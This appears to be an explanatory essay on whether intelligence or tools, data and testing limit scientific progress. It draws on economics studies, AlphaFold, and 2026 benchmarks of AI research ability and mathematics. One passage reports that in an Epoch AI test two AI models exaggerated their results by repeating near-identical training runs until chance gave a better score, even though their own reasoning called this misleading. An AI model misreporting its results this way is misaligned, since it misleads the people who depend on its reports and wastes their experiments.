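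Large differences in scientists' output can come from small differences in ability, so they don't show that the best scientists are hundreds of times as able as the rest, or that a superintelligence would extend the pattern. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley suggested that publishing a paper depends on several skills whose effects multiply, such as finding a good problem, working on it effectively, recognising a result and writing it up. If there are eight such skills and one scientist is 50% better at each, they will produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. An advantage of only 10% in each skill would roughly double output.

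Shockley's explanation gives some reason to expect a lot from superintelligence, since modest improvements in every skill would together increase output enormously. But intelligence may not improve all eight skills. If it improved only four, a 50% advantage in each would multiply output by about five.

Luck and early success also widen the differences in output. Someone who happens to make a discovery at 28 may get a larger laboratory, which leads to more discoveries and more money. Many people with a single paper never tried to publish more, because they left for jobs in industry or teaching. Paper counts also give senior scientists full credit for work done largely by their teams. We therefore can't infer how unevenly ability is spread from the distribution of output.

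### Extrapolating beyond human talent

The talent differences economists have been able to study are fairly small compared with what people expect from superintelligence. The stars who died suddenly had published about 140 papers on average, while their collaborators had published 88 and were about eight years younger. Olympiad contestants vary widely in how well they solve hard problems, but they are all human teenagers, and the maximum score is 42 points.

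The changes in numbers were small too. The Soviet arrivals increased the number of American mathematicians by about 1%, whereas a company running AI researchers might multiply a field's workforce a hundredfold. An effect too small to measure after a 1% increase could be enormous, or could disappear, after an increase 10,000 times as large.

The constraints might also be different. Copies of an AI wouldn't need university posts, so they wouldn't push young mathematicians out of research as the émigrés did, unless universities cut jobs in response. They would need computing power and, in many fields, laboratories. Human attention could become much scarcer. Borjas and Doran suggest that new research becomes part of a field's knowledge only when leading researchers take the time to absorb it, and people couldn't absorb a hundred times as many papers. AI readers could take over much of that work,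 but then people would have to decide how far to trust results they hadn't checked.

The most important possibility is that a superintelligence could find leads no human would ever find, and even a very large study of human scientists could not show what those leads would be worth. Economists can sometimes measure how much it helps when an abler human finds a lead earlier, perhaps ten years before anyone else.

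## What happens to science when tools and data are gained or lost

Economists have also studied events that took away scientists' tools or data but left the scientists in place, and reforms that gave scientists more of either. If tools and data limit progress, the same scientists should achieve much less after a loss and more after a gain.

### Fires and floods in laboratories

In January 2002 a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz destroyed the equipment and materials of two laboratories doing cancer-related research. The university put the cost at $4 million. One of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

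Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, collected about a hundred such accidents, crimes and natural disasters in Europe and North America, excluding any with casualties. They matched each of 244 affected laboratory heads with a scientist elsewhere who had a similar field, publication record and career stage before the event.

The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers afterwards and showed no sign of recovering even 20 years later. Their output of papers in the top 5% for quality fell about twice as much as their output in the bottom half. Scientists who lost less than $100,000 of equipment were hardly affected, and nor were those whose own laboratories escaped a disaster elsewhere in their department, so general disruption doesn't explain the decline.

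Scientists who lost only equipment and materials that suppliers sell recovered within about two years, but those who lost instruments, specimens or strains they had made themselves usually didn't. This helps explain Waldinger's finding that bombed German departments recovered. A department can buy standard equipment and hire new people, but one scientist can't easily repeat a decade of preparation. A faster thinker could redesign a lost instrument quickly, but would still need time to breed a new strain.

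Scientists in older laboratories were an exception. After losing equipment they had built themselves, they tended to change research direction, and their output recovered. Baruffaldi and Gaessler suggest that the old equipment had tied these scientists to topics with few opportunities left, though heads of older laboratories may also have had more collaborators and money to help them recover.

A shortage of mice had a similar effect. In 1989 a fire at the Jackson Laboratory, which had the world's largest mouse-breeding facility, killed about 400,000 mice. Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler found in *Fire and Mice* (2020) that scientists affected by the shortage published more on topics new to them. Evidently, some researchers have other leads they could pursue but keep to the ones that suit their tools.

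### Scientists cut off by the First World War

When war broke out in 1914, British and French scientists lost touch with their German colleagues, who had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Journals arrived late, if at all, and organisers cancelled international conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted German and Austrian scientists. Laboratories on both sides kept their equipment but lost news of each other's discoveries, an important source of leads.

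Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, estimate that the share of citations going to recent work from the opposing side fell by about 85%, but citations to that side's pre-war work did not fall in the same way. If scientists had refused to cite the enemy, citations to both old and new work should have fallen, so they probably hadn't seen the new work.

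The economists then compared scientists who had relied on the best research from the other side, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists cut off from the research they relied on also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations. Wartime deaths of scientists don't explain the difference, and it remains when the economists leave out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons.

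A small amount of research accounted for most of the effect. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers from abroad lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. If these papers mattered mainly as sources of leads, a few very good leads are worth more than many ordinary ones.

The more productive half of scientists also lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half. Iaria and colleagues take this as a sign that talent and access to new research are complements. Part of the gap is expected because someone who publishes ten papers has more to lose than someone who publishes one. But even if everyone lost the same percentage, new findings would be worth more to more able scientists. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence might get more out of each new finding than people do, and so lose more if the findings stopped.

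### Genes, mice and satellite images

Sometimes the data exist but are expensive or come with restrictions. Around 2000, the company Celera was racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. Celera sequenced 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, before the public project did. Companies had to pay for these data and negotiate a licence for any product based on them until the public project sequenced the same genes, which it had finished doing by 2003.

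Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared Celera's genes with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each Celera gene affects traits or diseases, compared with 2.1 for each of the other genes. Laboratories used 3% of Celera's genes in diagnostic tests and 5.4% of the others.

Celera's genes might have been less promising to begin with, so Williams also looked at whether research on a gene increased when its restrictions ended, and whether genes restricted for longer did worse. Across these comparisons, the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%. The restrictions lasted two years at most, but their effects were still visible in 2009. Celera may still have helped science overall, because the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera began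 competing with it.

In the late 1990s academic researchers gained much easier access to certain genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of making them and had placed strict conditions on their use. DuPont's agreements with the US National Institutes of Health gave academics a free licence and made the mice available through the Jackson Laboratory. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared citations to papers describing these mice with citations to papers describing other mice. Williams reports that an earlier version of the study found that citations to the affected papers rose by 20–40% relative to the rest.

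Most of the extra citations came from researchers or institutions that hadn't cited the paper before. The new work also appeared in a wider range of journals and used keywords that nobody had linked to those mice. Murray and colleagues conclude that easier access opened entirely new lines of research. The mice were tools, but making them available also increased the number of leads people pursued.

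Satellite images had a similar effect. Nagaraj and colleagues, in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (2020), studied about 24,000 publications that used images from NASA's Landsat satellites. When the images became cheaper and easier to share, scientists used them to produce more, better and more diverse research.

These three studies probably overstate the gain to science as a whole, because they don't count the work people gave up to use the new tools and data. The studies of laboratory disasters and the First World War largely avoid this problem because they follow scientists' output across topics.

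### What AlphaFold needed

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, which largely determine what they do. Biologists had worked for half a century on predicting these shapes from the order of the amino acids. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, could do this for many proteins with an accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements. According to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), measuring one structure with X-rays can take years and cost about $100,000. A database now offers 200 million predicted structures for free.

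AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in the Protein Data Bank. The bank opened in 1971. It held about 70,000 structures in 2010 and 170,000 in 2020. Measuring them all again at $100,000 each would cost $17 billion.

Researchers also had a reliable way to compare methods. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and judges score the predictions from 0 to 100. Teams can't look up the answers because the structures are unpublished, and they can't pick only the proteins their programs handle well because the organizers choose them.

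The program also relied on evolutionary evidence. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across related proteins are probably close together. AlphaFold 2 used a new neural network to turn these patterns into a three-dimensional structure, and training the network took a lot of computing power.

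In 2010 the best CASP entries scored about 40 or less on the hardest proteins. A shortage of measured structures probably wasn't the main reason. Researchers later retrained a copy of AlphaFold 2 on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual training set, and it reached most of its full accuracy. The Protein Data Bank already held several times that many chains in 2010, though biologists had sequenced far fewer related proteins to compare than they later would.

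Computing was a more serious obstacle. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, computing that cost $100,000 in 2020 would have cost nearly $6 million in 2010. That was too much for most laboratories but tiny compared with the cost of the structures. But nobody knew what to do with so much computing power. Neural networks only began to dominate image recognition in 2012, and the transformer, a design that AlphaFold 2 built on, dates from 2017. So the lack of a method probably mainly limited progress in 2010, and expensive computing made it harder to develop one. A superintelligence might have found a method years earlier if someone had paid for its experiments.

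By 2020 many groups had access to the structures, the protein sequences and the published techniques. DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold scored about 59 on the hardest proteins in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87. A clever idea wasn't the only reason for DeepMind's success, since it also had more computing power than university groups and a large team working full-time. But within months of DeepMind outlining its approach, a group at the University of Washington built a program that came fairly close to AlphaFold 2 using much less computing power. This suggests that the method was still the limiting factor in 2020.

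Intelligence could achieve so much at that point because thousands of people had spent decades making the measurements. The same ingenuity would have achieved far less in 1975, when there were only a few dozen structures to learn from.

### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

AI now helps scientists with a much wider range of work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, drew on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists. The scientists surveyed said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of this time on more research.

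But 41% of the scientists surveyed also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI.

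A growing backlog suggests that testing is the constraint, because extra hypotheses add nothing while they wait in a queue. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month. It used to think of ten a month, of which 20% were right, and AI now contributes another ten. The benefit depends on how good the new ones are:

| New hypotheses each month | Right hypotheses among them | Found with 10 tests | Found with 20 tests |
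|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from people | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 from people, 10 equally good ones from AI | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 from people, 10 from AI of which 2% are right | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The table assumes that the laboratory can't tell good hypotheses from bad ones and picks which to test at random. The backlog grows by ten a month in both AI cases, but the best response depends on how good AI's hypotheses are. If they are as good as people's, doubling the number of tests doubles discoveries. If they are poor, the laboratory finds fewer right answers than it did before AI, and doubling its tests only brings it back to roughly the earlier number. It would do better to ignore AI's suggestions or get a better AI.

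The survey doesn't show which case is more common. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that it didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half the scientists also said AI encouraged them towards safer projects. The hypotheses behind such projects may often be correct but not very important, and a backlog of them would do little harm to science.

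Another study gives some reason to think good ideas are still scarce. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI. Data analysis made up about a third of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), but surveyed scientists ranked both coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A laboratory can have more hypotheses than it can test and still have few good ones. Researchers could find out how often this happens by recording whether the share of tested hypotheses that prove correct falls as the backlog grows.

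Checking AI's work also takes time. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Codreanu points out that the effort required depends on the field. People can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about what a protein does, they have to make the protein and test it in a living system.

### Clinical trials and regulation

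Testing is especially slow and expensive in medicine. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, argues that clinical trials and regulation will hold medicine back more than ever as AI improves. Trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Even if AI eliminated the five years of work before trials, developing a drug would still take seven years, down from twelve.

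Teslo also points out that the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research fell for decades, even though scientists' tools improved enormously. Another of Teslo's examples is KJ, a baby whom doctors saved with a gene-editing treatment made for him alone. The scientists behind it know how to make similar treatments for other children, but manufacturing them is too expensive, partly because of regulation.

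An employee of an AI company told Teslo that AI would soon be persuasive enough to change such things. Teslo is sceptical and compares medicine with housing, where builders have had better technology for decades but politics keeps homes expensive.

KJ's case is a strong example, because another brilliant idea about gene editing would do little for the next child. The fall in approvals per dollar is weaker evidence, because better tools don't necessarily improve judgement about which drugs to test, and the cost of each successful drug includes all the failures. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market. If testing each one costs $100 million on average and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $1 billion. If better choices raised the success rate to one in four, each success would cost $400 million under the same regulations.

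Each drug would still take seven years to test, but patients would get two and a half times as many new drugs from the same number of trials. So Teslo's argument is much stronger as a claim about when the first AI-designed drugs will arrive than about how many will eventually follow.

### Getting more from each experiment

There is some evidence that choosing better drugs to test can make trials more productive. The fall in approvals per dollar has eased over the past decade, and Teslo attributes this partly to better predictions of which drugs will work, for example from genetics. Drugs aimed at a protein that human genetics links to the disease have succeeded more than twice as often as other drugs. But some of the improvement came from companies shifting towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often demand less evidence.

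An imperfect simulation can also replace many experiments. Suppose ten molecules out of 1,000 would make good drugs, and a laboratory can test 50. If it picks them at random, it will find an average of 0.5 good ones. Suppose instead that a simulation first classifies each molecule, and is right 90% of the time. It will label nine of the good molecules and 99 of the bad ones as good. Testing 50 of these 108 will find about four good ones, more than eight times as many as picking at random. If the simulation were right 99% of the time, the laboratory would need only about 20 tests to find nearly all ten.

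A simulation this accurate usually needs a lot of data, as AlphaFold did. Hall notes that such data are hard to get for larger and more complex experiments. Teslo points out that medical trials produce the human data needed to train better models. If companies ran fewer trials because of AI, they would have less data to train it on. Robots could produce more data, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that today's automated laboratories are expensive and mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

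A better instrument can make every later experiment more informative. The physicist Mario Krenn develops software that searches for new designs of physics experiments. He started with quantum experiments and then extended the approach to other areas of physics, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025). Krenn thinks the possible designs include a fantastic new microscope and a fantastic new gravitational-wave detector. A computer can reject bad designs before anyone builds them. The detector would probably still take many years to build, but laboratories might have the microscope much sooner.

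## How well AI chooses research questions and experiments

A laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test has to choose among them, so AI's usefulness there depends on its research taste as well as on how many ideas it produces. Research taste includes at least three skills, and finding the structure of DNA required all of them. Scientists had to choose the question when many biologists thought DNA was dull. They had to design experiments that could answer it, such as X-raying better samples. And they had to judge which approach would work, as Watson and Crick did when they built models instead of waiting for sharper X-ray images.

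An AI might be good at designing experiments, judging proposals or choosing research questions, but not all three. If it designs experiments well, laboratories can learn more in the limited time they have, but people still have to supply the questions. If it judges proposals well, it can pick the best hypotheses from a backlog. To add much to the supply of leads, it would have to choose good questions itself.

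Most tests of how well AI chooses research questions and experiments come from AI research, where experiments run on computers and often give results within hours. An AI that does well on these tests might do worse in biology, where feedback is slower.

### Designing experiments for a given question

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results when someone else has chosen the question. They wrote eight new tasks in AI research and kept them secret so that no model could learn the answers in advance. In an example they published, the task is to choose the best possible training set of 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) from a pool ten times as large in nine languages.

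A model could do well on such tasks just by being a good programmer, so Jaffe and Sherburn had the model they were testing only describe each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one every time, then wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip, not counting the model's own thinking.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford. The experts used the same coding agent as the models, with the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for judging the models.

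The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were few tasks and the results varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5 was probably more efficient than the best of two or three experts, but it's unclear by how much. Each attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

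The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear break in the trend.

Both can be true because each further improvement on a task usually takes longer than the last. Suppose an expert reaches half of their final score after 4 hours, 80% after 12 and 90% after 20. If a model ends below the expert, its multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the model's final score, divided by 40 hours:

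| Model's final score (expert's = 1) | Time the expert took to reach it | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 hours | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 12 hours | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 20 hours | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 40 hours | 1 |

Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.8, a 60% gain, triples the multiplier, while raising it from 0.8 to 1.0, a 25% gain, more than triples it. Steady progress in scores can therefore look like a sudden acceleration in efficiency as models approach the expert's level. Once a model passes that level, it can keep getting faster at reaching the expert's score without its final score rising much.

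The multiplier is the better measure if progress is limited by computing power for experiments, because with a higher multiplier a company could get the same results sooner on the same chips. The final score is a better guide to whether AI can get further than people, and this score has improved much more slowly.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found some evidence that thinking can replace experiments. When they made an older model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, it became about 38% more efficient, though the confidence interval includes no gain.

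The successful models mostly combined published techniques. An AI classifier found no new components in 540 of the models' submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments. It found none in the experts' submissions either, so this doesn't show that people are better at inventing. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anybody to invent much.

### Reading the results

The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's models, rarely repeated a run.

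*Unsatz* (2026) provides more evidence that interpreting data is a weak point for AI. Nine models had to find the hidden rules of 80 artificial worlds by buying experiments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 worlds and Fable 5.1 solved 38, while the others solved between 17 and 24. In 268 of the 490 failures, the model had enough data for someone who knew the form of the right equations to fit them and pass the final test.

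Failing agents would rarely have succeeded with better data. In worlds that GPT-6 Astra had solved, fitting the other agents' failed equations to Astra's data worked in only 11 of 197 cases. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that reasoners get much less out of their evidence than it contains. However, knowing the form of the equations is a large part of the answer, so the result doesn't show that a cleverer agent could have found the right equations from the same data.

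Models also rely on having a clear score to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a version of four TasteVal tasks that hid how they would score the submissions. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although a drop of this size on four tasks could be chance, and the experts used for comparison had seen their scores. Anthropic reports that automated research is already practical on problems where a computer can grade the outcome. It says the main bottleneck in its research on making AI systems behave as intended, known as AI alignment, is moving to the design of good tests. That work is close to choosing the research question, because it involves deciding what to measure.

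### Inventing a method

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI models could invent a method comparable to one that people had recently published. The human method, SDPO, trains a language model by having it teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and was told to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

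*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% by a more generous count, while Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods, and its method made training much slower.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though their own reasoning described this as misleading. A laboratory that relied on such reports would waste experiments on methods that don't work.

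Newer models couldn't match SDPO, although their training data probably covered it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the original paper. These models had an excellent lead, so a shortage of leads can't explain their failure.

But SDPO is only one method, and it sets a high standard because it's known to work. Many researchers look for better training techniques, and most of their ideas presumably fail. An ordinary human team with 3,000 hours of chip time might not have matched SDPO either. Epoch AI would need to give some human teams the same task to find out.

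AI does better when it can try many ideas and keep whichever score best. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) used such a search to find a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard one. But the search often stopped improving early. Training a model on the results improved its average idea but not its best one, because the model converged on simple ideas.

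### Two unpublished research questions

Most research doesn't come with a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers by human researchers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a table of data differs from the data a model was prepared for.

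The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, with $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded the two papers on a scale from 1 to 6. One got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical problems without help. Their first hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. Kirgis and colleagues found five main reasons why the agents failed anyway:

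- **Poor judgement about evidence.** They rejected hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no method of that kind could work.
- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it noticed many of the flaws that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats or claiming less.
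- **Failure to start again.** Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after that, though they had days left.
- **Poor use of resources.** Both spent less than half of the $3,000.
- **Forgotten instructions.** They ignored rules about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

Weak tests are especially harmful when an agent never returns to an idea it has rejected. If a test detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that drops every hypothesis that fails will lose 70% of its good leads. These agents also tested their most ambitious ideas first, so they dropped those first. David Africa, one of the human authors, noticed that the agent replaced each idea it dropped with a smaller and duller one.

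The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But the agents' AI reviewer rejected the papers too, so human bias probably doesn't explain the result. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, though Sol spent its whole budget in just over two days. The study covered only two questions, which is a more serious limitation. The agents also couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged them to write up weak negative results.

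### Choosing the question

In all these tests, people chose the question. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, instead asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to choose questions about American politics and to design studies to answer them. The models produced more than 260 usable proposals. In this test, called SnyderBench, doctoral candidates and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of well-known papers by the political scientist James Snyder, who had been Hall's adviser. Neither group of graders knew which were which.

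Graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, events that happen to let researchers tell cause from coincidence, such as the laboratory fires and sudden deaths that economists have used to study science. Graders still rated most of these models' questions as less important than Snyder's.

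A proposal has an advantage over a published study because it can rely on records that may turn out to be missing. Some of Snyder's papers are also decades old, and standards of study design have risen since. On the other hand, Snyder's best-known papers are hard to match on choice of question, since they probably became well known partly because their questions turned out to matter. The human graders also didn't consistently agree on which questions were better, so we can't tell how large the models' disadvantage is.

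*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) examined a much larger sample of 219,655 AI-generated ideas in 12 scientific fields. Each set of ideas started from five published papers, and software measured how similar the ideas were to one another and to those papers. The AI ideas were less varied than human papers, scoring 0.554 compared with 0.599 on a scale where higher numbers mean more variety. They were also closer to their starting papers, at an distance of 0.322, than later human papers that cited those same papers, at 0.410.

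The difference in variety is fairly small. The difference in distance may be partly an artefact, because scientists often cite a paper in passing in work about something else, whereas the agents had to start from the five papers. Four of the five models were also small. But the agents were instructed to be original, and in some prompts to propose ideas unlike anything seen before.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI would choose the same research as people. The researchers gave six models the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers that people published in 2026. Another AI model judged whether the ideas matched. The baseline was how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their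 ideas.

In IdeaTaste, the proposals matched human papers much more often on the problem than on the approach to solving it. In SnyderBench, the models were better at design than at choosing questions. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a proposal can match a popular problem that isn't important, and a good design can differ from the one people chose. IdeaTaste also included small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

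### Judging which proposal will work

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether models can identify their own best ideas. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once alone and once as a team of copies. The models ranked their experiments and forecast the results. Other AI agents then ran nearly all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, which most studies of research ideas never test.

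Three AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments, or 47%, to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that AI reviewers thought few researchers would suggest. Different models often proposed the same idea. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or in teams.

The models were less good at choosing among their proposals. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke couldn't show that it was better than taking the experiment they had written first. Their forecasts were more accurate than assuming the average success rate, but not measurably better than those from a fresh copy of the same model that hadn't done the background reading. The study covered only seven papers, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Two of the three auditors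 were also among the models that had proposed experiments.

Forecasting is easier when earlier results are available. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments from their descriptions and the scores of earlier experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. Reliable predictions of this kind could save a lot of laboratory time.

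AI is also an imperfect judge of other people's taste, partly because people disagree. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-written proposals. When two of them compared the same pair, they agreed about overall quality 57% of the time. The best AI judge matched the experts' preferences 73% of the time, though on a somewhat different measure.

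### Whether human choices are a good standard

Matching what people choose is a poor test of whether an AI can find leads that people miss. Swanson's proposal to treat Raynaud's syndrome with fish oil would have scored badly on a test that compared it with what specialists were about to publish. Researchers also follow fashions and avoid topics that are hard to fund, and an AI that copied their choices would do the same.

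The IdeaTaste results give some reason to doubt that matching human ideas measures taste. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025, matched up to 6% of the content of human ideas in machine-learning systems, where the human level was 13.6%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came out 15 months later and never exceeded 2.4%. By this measure, the older model has much better taste, which is hard to believe. The people writing in 2026 could also respond to results and tools that the models didn't know about, so even a very good researcher working from the 2025 literature would have fallen short of the human level.

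Zhong and colleagues tried to answer this objection by asking experts to compare proposals with the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst, and the AI proposals' biggest weakness was that the experts didn't expect them to succeed. This is fairly good evidence that most of the unusual proposals were weak. It is weaker evidence about the best few, which matter most if a handful of discoveries account for much of a field's progress. The experts might also have rejected some good ideas because they were unfamiliar.

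Carrying out an AI's research ideas is a better test than asking experts to rate them. Kanke describes an earlier study in which experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. When researchers carried out the ideas, the AI's advantage disappeared. This test is practical for small experiments, but the value of a research question may take decades to become clear. Testers could instead train an AI only on old literature, as Hassabis proposes, and check whether it picks questions that later proved important.

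### How fast each skill is improving

AI is now good at designing experiments for a question someone else has chosen, at least when results come back quickly and have a clear score. This skill seems to be improving fastest. SnyderBench and TasteVal cover very different subjects, but both show a marked improvement in experiment design around the start of 2026. AI is still much weaker at interpreting results and recovering from failure. Owen and Bye say recent models do far better on their test than models would have a year ago, so these weaknesses may not last. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the two-question study, says researchers still need to measure how quickly agents can overcome them.

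AI can judge to some extent which proposals will work, but this ability is improving more slowly. If the trend in predicting TasteVal scores continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Kanke's results give no comparable trend for choosing among different experiments.

There is little evidence that AI is good at choosing research questions, or that it's getting better. In Tang and Yang's study, GPT-5.4's ideas were less varied than those of any of the four smaller models. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, but people had already chosen those problems. AI companies seem to see the same limitation. Kanke cites an assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found no evidence that any of four leading companies relied on AI agents to set their research agendas.

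## Where the leads came from in AI's 2026 discoveries

AI has shown little skill at choosing research questions, but in 2026 it solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mathematics is the cleanest test of whether a lack of intelligence can be what limits progress. A proof needs no laboratory or new data, so if more intelligence doesn't help there, it probably won't help much anywhere. Mathematicians also had much the same journals and open problems in November 2026 as two years earlier, while AI had become far more capable.

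The results came sooner than almost anyone expected. On 20 May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

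AI evidently supplied something that mathematics had been short of. That could have been intelligence, wide reading or sheer effort, and people may have supplied the leads. To find out, we can check for each discovery who posed the problem, who found the approach and what AI added.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over its method

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If they all ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of non-stop work, so the AI contributed a huge amount of work as well as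 intelligence.

People disagree about where the approach came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year. The software developer Simon Willison recounts that they used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, heavily and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this work, and that he knew of almost nobody else trying to produce a blow-up with a smooth force. He also said at the time that he didn't know how OpenAI's model had found its proof or whether it had used his data.

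OpenAI denies having seen the work. It says that what Buckmaster typed into Codex over the previous two months could not have influenced its model, according to KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026). The official statement of the prize problem allows a smooth force, so the choice of one doesn't prove that OpenAI borrowed the idea.

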